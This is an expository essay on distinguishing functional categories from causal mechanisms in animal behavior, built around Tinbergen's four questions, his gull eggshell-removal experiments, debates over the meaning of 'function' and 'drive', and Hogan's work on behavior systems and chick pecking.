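# Functional categories versus causal mechanisms in explaining behavior

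## Four questions to ask about any behavior

A functional explanation of a behavior describes what it is for, while a causal explanation describes the internal states, processes and triggering stimuli that produce it. Biologists now usually call these causes the behavior's mechanism. For example, a bird sits on eggs to keep them warm. This explains what the sitting is for, but not what in the bird's nervous system makes it settle on the nest or get up again. People easily confuse the two kinds of explanation, partly because English uses "why" for both, and partly because most names for behavior, such as feeding, courtship and parental care, are names of purposes.

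The distinction comes from the study of animals, and philosophers of biology have since spent some fifty years analyzing the word "function". The distinction also applies to artificial agents. Forecasts of what an AI system will do often start from what would be useful to it, but a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about how the system works inside.

The usual starting point is *On Aims and Methods of Ethology*, a 1963 paper by Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist at Oxford who helped found ethology, the biological study of behavior. He wrote it for the sixtieth birthday of his colleague Konrad Lorenz. Tinbergen took three "major problems of biology" (causation, survival value and evolution) from the British evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley and added a fourth, ontogeny, the development of the individual.

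These become four questions about any behavior. The question of causation is what makes the animal do this now, given its internal state and the stimuli that reach it. The question of survival value is how doing it helps the animal survive and reproduce. The question of development is how the ability came about in the animal's own lifetime, through growth and experience. The question of evolution is what the behavior arose from, and how it arose and changed over the generations. "Causation" is narrower here than in everyday speech. Natural selection is a cause of behavior in the ordinary sense, but it belongs under the evolution question because it acted before the animal was born.

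The scheme was not entirely new in 1963. In *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, Beer (2020) finds an early form of the same division in Tinbergen's 1951 textbook. The 1963 paper stands out for how strongly it promotes one of the four questions, survival value. In *Tribute to Tinbergen*, a critical appraisal written fifty years later, Taborsky recalls that ethologists of the time worked mostly on causation, and few of them thought survival value could be studied by serious experiment. Tinbergen disagreed and had just carried out such experimental work himself.

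Many textbooks group the four questions into two categories. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr popularized a division between proximate causes, which operate within the life of the organism, and ultimate causes, which lie in the history of its species. Taborsky traces the idea back to a 1938 essay on breeding seasons by J. R. Baker. The proximate category covers causation and development, and the ultimate category covers survival value and evolution. Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer home in New Hampshire on the night of August 25. The proximate causes of its departure were the shortening days and a cold air mass that had just come through. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects, which are not available in a New Hampshire winter, and that the history of its species had given it a genetic constitution that responds to such cues.

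The pairing is useful, but "ultimate" does not mean deeper or more real. Grouping survival value with evolution also makes it easy to confuse what a behavior does for the animal today with what it did for the animal's ancestors, and the two can differ.

### One behavior, four answers

Black-headed gulls nest on the ground in crowded colonies. After a chick hatches, a parent flies off with the empty shell, usually within a couple of hours, and drops it some distance away. According to *Empty Shells*, a short essay from Stanford University, the trip leaves the chicks and remaining eggs unguarded for up to ten seconds, which is long enough for a passing predator to grab one.

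Tinbergen and five co-workers studied eggshell removal by black-headed gulls in the sand dunes near Ravenglass, on the coast of Cumberland in northern England. They published the main results in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* (Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues, 1962). They also made a silent film of the work, the University of Oxford's *Eggshell removal in Black-headed Gull, Colour Silent Print, Tinbergen*. Its opening title cards list two separate questions: "What is the survival value of the response?" and "Which stimuli elicit it?"

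*Eggshell Removal in Shorebirds* (Molly and Jennifer, 2006), a student page about the experiments, lists five explanations Tinbergen proposed for the survival value of removing eggshells. The sharp edges might injure the chicks, an empty shell might trap an unhatched egg, or the shells might interfere with brooding, harbor bacteria, or reveal the nest to predators that hunt by sight. A comparison between species already gave reason to doubt several of these. The kittiwake, a gull that nests on cliffs, does not remove its shells, though its chicks are presumably as easy to cut or infect as any others.

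The last hypothesis assumes that the brood is camouflaged, so the group tested that first. They laid out 82 naturally colored eggs and 82 white ones in the dunes. Carrion crows, herring gulls and black-headed gulls took 14 of the natural eggs and 41 of the white. Next, the group put ordinary eggs under a few straws, half of them with an empty shell about 10 cm away. Crows and herring gulls found 39 of the eggs with a shell beside them and 13 of those without. According to the Stanford University essay, the eggs with shells had slightly better cover, which should have worked against the result. In a further series, fewer eggs were lost when the shell was farther away. Predators took 63 eggs with the shell at 15 cm, 48 with it at 100 cm and 32 with it at 200 cm.

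These counts are good evidence of a benefit but a less reliable measure of its size in nature, because the eggs lay in the dunes without parents to defend them. Tinbergen knew this. In the 1963 paper, as Taborsky notes, he described how to run the experiment as a strict test and named survival in the natural environment as the final standard.

To answer the second question, the group had to go to the nests and watch gulls remove objects, which the predation tests had not involved. They placed dummies, many of them bent strips of metal, on or near the rim and varied their color, shape, size and distance from the nest. The gulls carried off objects of every color, but they removed khaki (the ground color of the egg) and white ones most often and green ones very rarely. They removed real eggshells more often than rings of the same color, and rings more often than angled strips. The farther an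 object lay from the nest, the less often they removed it.

That left the question of how a gull tells an egg from an empty shell. The two look very similar, but the gull rolls a stray egg back into the nest with its bill and carries an empty shell away. Tinbergen (1961), in *Eidoppen zijn gevaarlijk 3* ("Eggshells are dangerous"), describes models that his group built to test the possible cues separately. The group left each model on the rim of a nest for up to fifteen minutes and recorded what the bird did.

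| Object on the rim of the nest | Trials | Gull rolled it in | Gull carried it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blown egg (intact but empty) | 26 | 24 | 0 |
| Shell filled flush with plaster | 27 | 20 | 0 |
| Blown egg with a small flange of shell glued on | 19 | 6 | 12 |
| Shell filled with cotton wool | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Shell with a chick's weight of lead inside | 25 | 4 | 5 |

The gulls treated the plaster-filled shell as an egg, and none tried to carry it off, although a person can easily see that it is broken because the outline stops short. When the flange, a scrap of shell about 1 by 2 cm, stood upright on an otherwise whole egg, most birds carried the egg away. They also carried off shells filled with cotton wool, which fills the hollow but leaves the rim visible. So the main trigger is a thin edge, and hollowness has at best a small influence. Tests with later models suggested that a ragged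 edge works better than a smooth one and that white along the rim helps a little.

Tinbergen used lead weights to test why gulls don't throw out a chick along with its shell. A chick often lies half in its shell for a good while, with the thin edge in full view, yet his group never saw a gull throw out a chick this way. Gulls always nibble and lift a shell before they fly off with it, so Tinbergen suspected that the chick's weight stops them, rather than the sight of it. He glued a flat piece of lead deep inside a shell, where it hardly showed. Gulls removed an ordinary shell in 13 trials and the weighted one in 5, though in three of those 5 they only made a start and in two they dragged the shell a little way. (The Stanford essay slightly exaggerates in reporting that no gull removed a weighted shell.) Most of the birds nibbled, sometimes lifted the shell, let go, and began again a few moments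 later, apparently having learned nothing. Tinbergen concluded that removal consists of two acts in sequence: the sight of a thin edge triggers nibbling, and the gull then carries the shell off if it is light. He added that the test could not rule out a further response to the sight of the chick.

The predation counts would have been the same if gulls recognized shells by smell, or if they cleared the nest rim every evening regardless of what lay on it, and the tests at the nest would have given the same results in a colony that no crow ever visited. The two sets of results also point to different features of the shell. The conspicuous white lining is most likely what endangers the brood, but gulls respond chiefly to the shell's edge, and khaki, the color of a camouflaged egg, is among the best colors for a dummy. The timing doesn't match either, since gulls will remove shells from well before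 the first egg until about a week after hatching. They will also remove nearly any other strange object that is not too large. Some of this looseness probably does no harm, and some of it may help to keep the nest inconspicuous. The weak response to green looks useful too, as Tinbergen pointed out, since a gull that responded to green would strip the leaves that hide its own nest. But the predation counts could not have revealed these details of the response, which had to be found by testing gulls at the nest.

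The evidence on development is thinner. Gulls breeding for the first time remove shells that experimenters put in their nests even before any egg is laid, so they don't need experience with their own eggs and chicks to do it. The Stanford University essay attributes this to their genes, which is plausible, although a first-time breeder has already handled many objects. Learning plays some part in any case. In what Tinbergen and colleagues call a pilot test, gulls that had incubated black eggs responded better to black shell dummies than other gulls did.

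Biologists study the evolution of a behavior by comparing related species. Comparing gulls would reveal little about ancestry unless they formed a single line of descent, so Tinbergen, in *On Adaptive Radiation in Gulls (Tribe Larini)* (1964), first argues from their shared displays that they do. Most gull species remove their eggshells from the nest. The kittiwake does not, and its chicks are not camouflaged. Both traits fit its habitat, since few predators can reach a nest on a narrow ledge of a sheer cliff. Montevecchi, in *Eggshell Removal By Laughing Gulls* (1976), adds the sandwich tern and the royal tern to the exceptions within the wider family. This pattern suggests that shell removal is old in the group and that the kittiwake lost it after moving to the cliffs, though Tinbergen noted that nobody had yet made a complete survey.

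### Three senses of "function"

"The function of shell removal is to protect the brood" can mean any of three things, depending on the sense of "function", and each needs its own evidence. Writers also make functional claims without using the word. Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, point out that textbook authors do this when they write that gulls remove shells "to protect their young".

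The most modest sense of "function" is current usefulness. A behavior has a function in this sense if it brings a benefit now, whatever its history. For an animal, the benefit is to survival and reproduction. Researchers support such a claim by comparing how animals fare with and without the behavior, in something close to their actual surroundings. The predation experiments provide this kind of evidence.

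To call something a trait's selected effect is to make a claim about the past. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is F when X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied the "because" to natural selection. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder 1994) quotes Neander's version, on which the function of a trait is whatever traits of that type did that contributed to ancestors' fitness and so caused selection of the underlying genes. A selected effect therefore explains why the trait exists, which a present benefit alone cannot do. Showing that an effect was selected requires evidence that ancestors varied in the trait, that offspring inherited the variation, and that this effect, rather than another effect of the same trait, made the difference to how many survived. Amundson and Lauder,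 who write mainly about anatomy, think biologists can rarely show this for a particular structure.

The evidence is better for the gulls than for most cases. The habit is missing in a species that has no camouflage to protect, as one would expect if it persisted in the others because it protected their camouflage. This is still an inference from a few species, and it is weaker than the inference to a present benefit from the counts of 39 eggs against 13.

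A trait can also fit one of the two senses but not the other. In *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, Griffiths distinguishes adaptations, which evolved by natural selection, from adaptive traits, which raise fitness now. Every adaptation must once have been an adaptive trait, but some are no longer useful. Other traits are useful now but are too new or too accidental to be adaptations.

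British tits are the standard example of the second kind. In 1921 people near Southampton noticed small birds opening milk bottles on their doorsteps, and over the next decades the habit appeared across much of the country. James Fisher and Robert Hinde published a survey of the reports in 1949. The bird pecks or tears through the cap and drinks the cream, which is rich food for an animal of that size. Opening bottles is therefore useful to the tit, but natural selection did not produce the habit for the sake of cream. Doorstep bottles were too recent, and the habit spread among living birds far faster than inherited differences could have carried it. Selection presumably did shape the behaviors that made it possible, such as pecking and tearing at bark to get at insects, and a readiness to try new foods. Getting insects may well be a selected effect of the pecking, while getting cream is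 a benefit it happened to bring once people began leaving bottles on doorsteps.

An experiment like the one on gulls, comparing tits that open bottles with tits that do not, might show that opening bottles gives the birds a real advantage. But that advantage would not explain where the behavior came from.

The third sense is causal role, which comes from a 1975 paper by the philosopher Robert Cummins. In this sense, one chooses a capacity of a whole system and explains it by the capacities of its parts. A part's function is what it contributes to the chosen capacity, regardless of its benefit or history. For example, gulls can clear away empty shells while leaving occupied ones alone. Within that system, nibbling and lifting have the causal role of testing the load. Tinbergen found evidence for this by changing the load while keeping the rest of the shell nearly the same. His evidence would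 be equally good if removing shells did not benefit the gulls at all.

Amundson and Lauder defend this sense of function because working anatomists use it. They cite Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, who count everything a muscle can do, given its form, among its functions. An anatomist may want to know how a muscle behaves at 40 percent of its resting length, even if the living animal never contracts it by more than 10 percent. The usual complaint is that causal roles are too easy to assign, since any part of anything has a function if we choose the right capacity to explain. Cummins accepted that there is no sharp line and proposed judging an analysis by how much it explains. It explains a lot when the parts do simpler and different things from the whole and their organization is complex, and very little when there is hardly any organization to describe. That seems a fair answer, though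 it makes a causal-role function depend in part on what the investigator set out to explain. Griffiths notes, for example, that a pathologist can ask what a trait contributes to a disease.

Function in the sense of causal role does not fit neatly into the contrast between function and mechanism, because describing the causal roles of a system's parts is describing its mechanism. In Tinbergen's scheme, "the function of nibbling is to test the weight" is therefore a claim about causation, while "the function of removal is to protect the brood" is a claim about survival value or evolution, even though both use the word "function".

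Allen and Bekoff prefer the selected-effect sense of "function" for most claims about behavior but still allow the causal-role sense, and Griffiths holds that the ordinary theory of evolution by natural selection needs both. There seems little point in arguing over the word as long as writers make clear which claim they are making.

### How separate are the questions?

Taborsky argues that the four-question scheme taught in introductory behavior courses contains a logical mistake, because the questions overlap. Development is a change in the behavioral machinery, so it has causes. It also has survival value, since a chick has to stay alive while it grows. Survival value is one of the factors that drive evolution, so it can hardly be an alternative to it. Taborsky also points out that Tinbergen never claimed the questions were logically separate. In his 1963 paper, Tinbergen called the classification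 "pragmatic rather than logical."

Taborsky's own proposal is a two-by-two grid. One axis is the familiar division between ultimate and proximate, and the other separates the phenotype (the organism's traits) from the genotype (its genes). For the phenotype, the boxes are fitness effects and underlying mechanisms. For the genotype, they are evolution and the interaction of genes with the environment. Development becomes a dimension instead of a category, because one can ask about any of the four at any age. Taborsky has reservations even about this grid, because boxes tempt people to think the categories are strictly separate. According to Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen*, a later revision by Bergman and Beehner in 2021 keeps three kinds of cause on three time scales (the moment, the lifetime and evolutionary time) and treats current function as a consequence of the behavior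 rather than a cause. This has the advantage of separating present benefit from past selection, which the ultimate–proximate division groups together.

Taborsky is right that the processes depend on one another, as the gulls show. Black-headed gulls remove their eggshells much later than ringed plovers and oystercatchers, which do not nest in colonies. Tinbergen and colleagues attributed the delay to the danger from neighboring gulls, which eat mainly wet, newly hatched chicks. A parent therefore does better to stay on the nest until its chick has dried. A fact about survival value (wet chicks are in danger) supports a hypothesis about evolution (selection has delayed shell removal), and both concern a feature of the causal mechanism (its delay).

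But even when processes depend on each other, an answer to one question is not an answer to another. Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland had made this point in 2013, in a review for the same anniversary, while noting that an answer to one question can help in answering the others. The greedy neighbors are the reason the delay is useful, but that does not explain what keeps the parent on the nest. It might be the feel of a damp chick, a competing tendency to brood that fades by itself after an hour or so, or something else. To find out, one would have to damp and dry some chicks and see what the parent does.

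Part of the apparent entanglement also comes from the word "function." Taborsky writes that to understand how a mechanism works, one must ask why its components cause the overall function. This is true if "function" means causal role, because one must see how the parts produce the behavior, but it is false if "function" means survival value. Tinbergen could work out how the thin edge and the weight affect the gull's behavior without counting stolen eggs.

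He did learn from the stolen eggs where to look. By his own account, the function of the response gave the group a special interest in how gulls tell shells from eggs. The group then found through trials that gulls use the shell's thin edge as a cue.

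## Telling groups defined by purpose from groups defined by cause

Eggshell removal is a single response, so Tinbergen could ask separately what it achieves and what triggers it. This is harder when a writer must first sort many behaviors into groups. A black-headed gull sits on its eggs, carries off the shells, feeds its chicks and flies at crows. All four behaviors help the brood survive, so zoologists call them "parental behavior". This is a functional category, a group of behaviors that serve the same end. A causal category is a group of behaviors controlled by the same internal or external factors. The gull's parental behaviors may also form a causal category, but that depends on its nerves and hormones and can't be determined by counting surviving chicks.

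### From a shared result to a drive

Writers who confuse the two kinds of group usually start by grouping behaviors that have the same result and naming the group after that result, as in "parental" or "reproductive" behavior. This step is sound, but they then apply the adjective to something inside the animal. They say, for example, that a gull sits on its eggs because it has a strong "parental drive".

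"Drive" was a common term in twentieth-century behavioral science for an internal state that pushes an animal toward a class of behaviors. It partly replaced "instinct". In *A Re-Examination of the Concept of Instinct*, Allee, Nissen and Nimkoff (1953) describe a tendency to keep "instinct" for the lower animals and to speak of "organic drives" in human beings. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later used the term in the phrase "AI drives".

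The last step adds two claims to the original observation. The first is that some internal state makes the gull sit on its eggs, which is almost certainly true, since something inside the bird must produce the behavior. The second is that the same state makes it feed chicks, carry off shells and attack crows, which could easily be false. Sitting might depend on a hormone and the feel of the eggs, attacking might depend on the sight of a crow, and shell removal might depend on the shell's thin edge. The four behaviors would help the chicks just as much if they came from four unconnected mechanisms.

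In *Ethology*, the zoologist Colin Beer (1964) reports that some older work on animal behavior treated all responses that serve one function as expressions of one instinct, and assumed that a single mechanism or drive lay behind it. If so, these responses would have to be closer to each other in their causes than to any response outside the group. Beer reports that tests of this assumption had shown that sorting responses by function need not give the same groups as sorting them by cause.

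Beer suggests two reasons why the step comes so easily. People explain their own actions by their goals, and they carry the habit over to animals. Zoologists also think a great deal about natural selection. If selection has favored a set of responses because together they achieve something useful, zoologists may be tempted to assume that one mechanism controls the whole set.

Timing is also a problem. Theiry (2005) points out that studying a trait's function means studying its effects, and a cause must come before its effect. The chicks' survival comes weeks after the sitting that helped bring it about, so it cannot have caused the gull to sit. The outcome could still enter the explanation because earlier gulls that sat may have left more young, which is a claim about selected effects, or because the gull may now have some representation of the outcome, which is a claim about mechanism. A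 writer can use the phrase "parental drive" without committing to either claim.

### Why the explanation goes in a circle

We might say that a gull is sitting on its eggs because its parental drive is strong this morning. If our only evidence for the strong drive is that the gull is sitting on its eggs, this explanation is circular.

Ethologists saw some of this danger early. Participants at a 1949 conference in Cambridge recommended replacing the older terms with "specific action potential", which most ethologists later called "tendency". The new term was to mean only how likely an animal was to perform a given behavior in a given situation. An animal with a strong tendency to flee was one that had often fled in that situation before. This kept imaginary mechanisms out of the definition, but a tendency could then no longer explain the behavior.

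Some writers used "tendency" to explain behavior. Beer's example in *Ethology* is van Iersel and Bol's 1958 study of preening in terns. The study starts with a tendency to approach the nest and a tendency to withdraw from it, apparently meaning the probability of each. But when van Iersel and Bol explain why approach has the probability it has, they usually cite those same tendencies. That explanation is informative only if "tendency" now means more than probability, and they don't make clear what else it means.

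Beer compares the problem to Ohm's law. If we measure the voltage *E* across a wire and the current *I* through it, we find that one is a constant multiple of the other, and we can write

*E* = *IR*

where *R* is the resistance. At this stage *R* is only a name for the ratio *E*/*I*. To say that the current is small because the resistance is high restates the measurements. It is different if resistance means that something in the metal obstructs the flow of electrons. That is a claim about the wire, and a physicist can test it by examining the metal. Psychologists call a term of the first sort an intervening variable and a term of the second sort a hypothetical construct.

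An intervening variable is still useful for prediction. Once we know *R*, we can predict the current at a voltage we have not tried, and once we know that a tern has often fled from people, we can expect it to flee again. We also learn something about a single event by attributing it to a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way, whatever produces it. If a tern flees because it is timid, it probably would have fled yesterday too, though we still don't know what makes it timid.

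To avoid this circularity, the investigator has to identify the state by some means other than the behavior it is supposed to explain. For example, one could measure a hormone in the blood, or note how long the bird has gone without sitting, and then see whether that predicts how readily it returns to its eggs. Changing the hormone level and observing the effect would be a stronger test. But showing that a hormone makes a gull sit would support only part of the claim that the gull has a parental drive. One would also have to show that the same hormone affects feeding, shell removal and attacks on crows.

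The ethologist Robert Hinde had a further objection to drives, which is strongest when the drive is named after its outcome. A single name suggests a single quantity that goes up and down. If so, different measures of the behavior, such as how soon it starts, how often it occurs and how long it lasts, should rise and fall together. Hinde showed that they often agree rather poorly. Beer found the same in gulls. Van Iersel and Bol had treated several measures as equally good signs of "incubation tendency", including how near a bird lands after an alarm and how readily it leaves when its mate arrives to take over. In Beer's studies, one measure could contradict the others. This suggests that several things inside the gull control incubation, and that the word "incubation" hides the differences between them.

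### Purpose in the definitions of McDougall and Tinbergen

The psychologist William McDougall gave the most influential early theory of instinct in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908). He defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice a certain class of objects, to feel a particular emotion when perceiving them, and to act toward them in a particular way or at least feel an impulse to. This definition mostly describes causes, but Hogan notes in *Structure and development of behavior systems* (1994) that by 1928 McDougall was insisting that the essence of an instinct is its goal.

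McDougall's position is more reasonable than it may sound, because by "goal" he meant something the animal strives for. If a woman walks to a shop to buy milk, her aim exists before she sets out and helps to cause the walk. So a goal can be part of a mechanism when the agent has that goal. But it is hard to find out whether an animal has a goal and which one. An observer can usually describe the goal of a behavior in more than one way, as Beer writes in *Instinct* (2018), an encyclopedia article that dates from the 1960s. A gull sitting on its eggs might be seeking warmth against its belly, contact with something round, or (least plausibly) surviving offspring. Watching the gull doesn't show which of these is its goal, and neither does knowing that the eggs survive better when it sits on them.

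McDougall listed human instincts based on what he took to be the primary emotions, and defended each by its probable survival value. Other writers used other criteria, with no agreed way to decide who was right. In the 1920s the sociologist L. L. Bernard surveyed some 400 authors. According to Allee and colleagues, he found about six thousand urges that somebody had called instinctive, including one to avoid eating the apples of one's own orchard. If a recognizable result is enough to justify naming an instinct, the list can grow indefinitely.

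Tinbergen's 1951 textbook, *The Study of Instinct*, was much more careful about mechanism. Tinbergen waited until more than halfway through the book to define an instinct, tentatively, as "a hierarchically organized nervous mechanism" that responds to impulses from inside and outside the animal with movements that "contribute to the maintenance of the individual and the species." The definition starts with a cause and ends with a function, which can be read as either current usefulness or a selected effect.

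Having both in one definition can cause a problem, even though most elaborate nervous mechanisms are probably useful. If the ending refers to current usefulness, a mechanism could stop being an instinct without any change in the animal. For example, if a species lost its only predator, its escape behavior would no longer contribute to any animal's maintenance, though the nerves, triggers and movements would be unchanged.

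Tinbergen counted instincts by their biological function. *The Study of Instinct* describes one hierarchy of nervous centers for each primary function. In the reproductive instinct, motivational impulses start at the top of the hierarchy and can produce courtship, territorial fighting, copulation, nest building or parental behavior, depending on how far down they have gone and which stimuli the animal meets. Beer objects that Tinbergen sorted the visible behaviors by the ends they promote and then assumed that the nervous system was organized the same way, a claim that needed evidence.

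Tinbergen did not treat every useful group of behaviors as an instinct. He saw no grounds, for example, for a "social instinct". Beer wrote in 2020 that Tinbergen largely conceded his critics' objections to the model's physiology and to its assumption of innateness. Tinbergen's 1963 paper on the four questions also includes the correction that behaviors serving a common purpose need not share a causal mechanism.

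### Two definitions of sexual behavior

Jerry Hogan, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, defines sexual behavior in two ways to show how much the two kinds of unit can differ. The structural definition covers the perceptual mechanisms that respond to sexual stimuli, a central mechanism that they activate, and the movements that occur when the central mechanism is active. The functional definition covers any behavior that leads to successful propagation of the species.

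Copulation that can produce young is sexual by both definitions, but much other behavior is sexual by only one. Some of the examples below come from Hogan, who mainly studied domestic fowl and their wild relatives, the junglefowl.

| Behavior | Sexual by structure? | Sexual by reproduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Copulation that can produce young | Yes | Yes |
| Human intercourse with contraception | Yes | No |
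| A chick a few days old mounting a model of a sitting bird | Probably | No |
| A courtship display that fear and aggression control | No | Yes |
| Fighting for a territory in which to breed | No | Yes |

The Dutch ethologist J. P. Kruijt saw junglefowl chicks mount and tread on a model at three or four days old, although males did not fully copulate with living partners before four months. At about two months, young males directed incomplete sexual behavior equally often at males and females. This early behavior could not produce offspring, but its movements are those of adult mating and seem to be linked to the central sexual mechanism from early on.

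The courtship display is odd in the opposite way. In many species courtship is necessary for reproduction, so it clearly belongs in that functional category, but it may depend on the same internal states as fighting and fleeing. In a territorial species, a breeding male attacks members of his own species that come too close. When a female approaches to mate, he may be about as ready to attack her, or to retreat, as to court her. Tinbergen and others proposed that some courtship postures come from this conflict. On this account, the posture helps the pair to mate even though sexual motivation doesn't produce it.

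Explaining a display by "conflict" is a hypothesis about causes, and like any other it can become circular. Beer notes in *Ethology* that if "conflict" only means that the bird is equally likely to approach and to withdraw, it adds nothing to what an observer has already seen. If it means that two internal mechanisms are active together, there should be other evidence of them. Writers on displays also used "conflict" for opposed selection pressures, one favoring animals that come together and the other animals that keep apart. A posture could be an evolutionary compromise between such pressures even if no two mechanisms compete inside the bird today.

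Courtship does sometimes belong to the sexual system. Hogan includes "waltzing", in which the male circles the hen with one wing lowered, among the motor patterns of the adult rooster's sexual system. Young males first waltz in other contexts, and the behavior comes under sexual control only gradually, through sexual experience. A behavior can therefore move from one causal category to another within a bird's life, so a classification that is correct for adults may be wrong for juveniles.

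In Hogan's account, testosterone acts on both the aggressive and the sexual system of the rooster. Grouping behaviors by their sensitivity to testosterone would therefore put fighting and copulation together. That category would be causal, but it would match neither "aggression" nor "reproduction". Behaviors that share a hormone may still differ in their triggering stimuli, so there is no single correct way to group behaviors by cause, and a writer who claims a common cause should say which one.

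### Hogan's behavior systems and Timberlake's

Hogan's structural definition of sexual behavior is one case of a more general concept, the behavior system, which is any organization of perceptual, central and motor mechanisms "that acts as a unit in some situations". Each mechanism is an arrangement of nerve cells, which need not be in one place, and researchers can infer it from behavior without opening the brain. Hogan compares this to Tinbergen's 1951 definition, but quotes only the opening, about a nervous mechanism, and leaves out the part about contributing to survival.

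The systems may overlap. In Hogan's general diagram, two systems share one perceptual mechanism and one motor mechanism. This fits the fowl well, since they peck when feeding, fighting and copulating. An observer who classifies each peck by a single purpose could easily miss that the same motor mechanism may produce all of them.

The American psychologist William Timberlake, who studied animal learning, also wrote about behavior systems but defined them by function. He was reacting to the standard account of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal that regularly precedes something like food. *Behavior Systems, Associationism, and Pavlovian Conditioning* (Timberlake, 1994) contrasts this account, which focuses on how the food strengthens associations according to general laws, with the behavior systems account, which focuses on how the learned response relates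 to the organization the animal had before training.

Timberlake looks for that organization by starting from what the animal has to do in its natural surroundings. Timberlake (2001) places the mechanisms of learning within "functional regulatory systems, such as feeding or defense", and illustrates this with Tinbergen's digger wasps. A digger wasp brings food to its offspring in a burrow. Tinbergen moved the landmarks around recently dug burrows and found that a wasp leaving to hunt had memorized where the landmarks were relative to the entrance. Someone who knows that the wasp has to find its way back with food has good reason to look for this kind of learning, and to look for it when the wasp leaves.

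Timberlake's definition is therefore better for deciding what to study and for guessing what a species will learn easily. It groups everything that bears on a task, including parts that may have little internal connection. Hogan's is better for predicting the effect of an intervention. If someone changes a hormone, removes a stimulus or damages part of the brain, the behaviors that change together will be those that share the affected mechanism, whatever their function. The wasp experiment, for example, supports a claim about memory but gives no reason to think that a single "provisioning drive" controls the digging, the hunting and the flight home.

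Hogan still uses some functional language. The 1994 paper names systems such as hunger, aggression and sex, and describes the hunger system as having perceptual mechanisms that "serve a food-recognition function". This is fine as long as the name is only a label and researchers use evidence about causes to decide what belongs in the system. A neutral label, such as "system 4", would be safer but much harder to remember.

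The best defense of functional names is that the two groupings often coincide. Hogan accepts that systems defined by structure and by function may often correspond closely, but adds that this is "by no means always the case". Some overlap is to be expected, because an animal often needs several behaviors in the same season or emergency, and shared control is one way to make them available together. Someone who reads "parental behavior" and guesses at a common cause may well be right, but the name alone does not show that there is one.

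An observer who already believes in a group can also build that belief into the data. In Beer's example, a researcher who wants to know how often two postures occur together leaves out cases where one of them appears in situations that seem unrelated to the other. Without an objective rule for leaving those cases out, the figure may show only how closely the researcher expected the two postures to go together.

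### A short test for a text

A sentence like "The tern went back to its nest because its incubation drive was high" may give a cause or only rename a purpose, and four checks will usually show which. A claim that fails them may still be true of the animal, but the writer has not yet given a reason to believe it.

1. Replace the name of the drive with "whatever makes it do this". If the sentence loses nothing ("the tern went back to its nest because whatever makes it go back was strong"), the name was not explaining anything.
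2. Ask how the writer knows that the state was present. "It went back" is circular. "It had not sat for six hours" or "its hormone level was high that morning" is not, provided that somebody has shown that these things make a tern more likely to return.
3. Ask what the behaviors in the group have in common apart from their result. If the answer is nothing, or nothing that anyone has looked for, the group is a functional category, and the writer cannot assume that what affects one member will affect the others.
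4. Check whether the supposed cause comes before the behavior. If the text explains the tern's return by the hatching of its eggs two weeks later, it needs either a history of selection or something in the tern now that represents the outcome, and the writer should say which.

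## Testing whether behaviors that serve one purpose share a cause

To find out whether sitting, feeding chicks, removing eggshells and attacking crows share a cause in a gull, a researcher has to change a possible cause and see which of the four behaviors change with it. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the behaviors in the functional category and choose a way to measure each. Add a few behaviors from outside the category for comparison.
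2. Pick a candidate cause that an experimenter can change, such as a hormone, the time since the last meal, a stimulus or a group of nerve cells.
3. Change that factor alone. Treat a second group of animals in exactly the same way except for the change.
4. Measure everything on the list, including the behaviors from outside the category.
5. Repeat the test at other ages and in other settings.

An experimenter might raise the gulls' level of prolactin, a hormone that promotes incubation in many birds, and then record how soon each gull returns to its eggs, how often it feeds its chicks, how many eggshells it removes and how close a stuffed crow can get before the gull attacks. Preening and sleeping could serve as the behaviors outside the category.

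| Behaviors in the category | Behaviors outside it | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| All change together | No change | The members share this cause, and it is fairly specific to them |
| All change together | Some change too | The members share this cause, but the causal category is wider than the functional one |
| Only some change | Either | The category is mixed, at least for this cause |
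| Some increase and others decrease | Either | The factor affects them all, but it is not a drive that pushes them all the same way |
| No change | Either | This factor is not a cause here, though the members may share another |

Even the result in the top row does not show that a single drive controls the whole category, since a gull with high prolactin still needs to see a crow before it attacks one. One behavior may also change only because another did. If hunger makes a bird walk more, the bird will find more grain and peck more, even if hunger has no direct effect on pecking. Placing grain within the bird's reach, so that it doesn't have to walk, would test whether hunger affects pecking directly.

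### Pecking and hunger in chicks

A domestic chick's feeding behavior includes walking about, scratching the ground, telling food from grit, pecking and swallowing. Hunger is the obvious candidate for a common cause, and an experimenter can increase it by withholding food.

Withholding food affects pecking in adult hens but not in newly hatched chicks. Hogan reports that chicks begin to peck within a few hours of hatching, but that their nutritional state doesn't influence pecking until they are about three days old. The delay probably does little harm, because a new chick still has yolk to live on. But this point about current usefulness doesn't explain what brings pecking under the control of hunger on day 3. By then the yolk has shrunk, the brain has matured and the chick has had two days of practice, and any of these might be responsible.

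Hogan's early experiments showed that the chick needs some experience of pecking, so growing older is not enough. He then proposed that the crucial experience is a peck followed by a swallow. His review, *The integration of pecking into the Hunger System in Young chicks*, concludes that this experience is both necessary and sufficient. Without it, a lack of food does not affect pecking, and a chick that has had it needs nothing more, not even nourishment. A chick that pecks and swallows sand should therefore gain the right experience, although sand has no food value.

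Other experimenters also separated swallowing from nourishment, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Effects of early ingestional experiences on the acquisition of appropriate food selection*, Hale and Green gave chicks a single feeding experience with either food or sand at half a day or two and a half days old. Only the older chicks that ate food got a lasting benefit. In a later session, chicks of both ages did not distinguish between food and sand when pecking, but those that had benefited from their first meal pecked more. In *Effect of initial-pecking consequences on subsequent pecking in young chicks*, Hale and Green injected chicks right after their first meal with either harmless saline or lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Five hours later, the older chicks given saline pecked faster than before, while the younger ones had not changed. Chicks of both ages pecked much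 less after lithium chloride. So a chick half a day old can apparently connect pecking with later illness, but not yet with later nourishment.

These results are compatible with Hogan's because Hale and Green measured how one meal affects later pecking, whereas Hogan asked what allows a shortage of food to increase pecking. Nourishment may well teach an older chick to peck more, even if something else first connects pecking to hunger.

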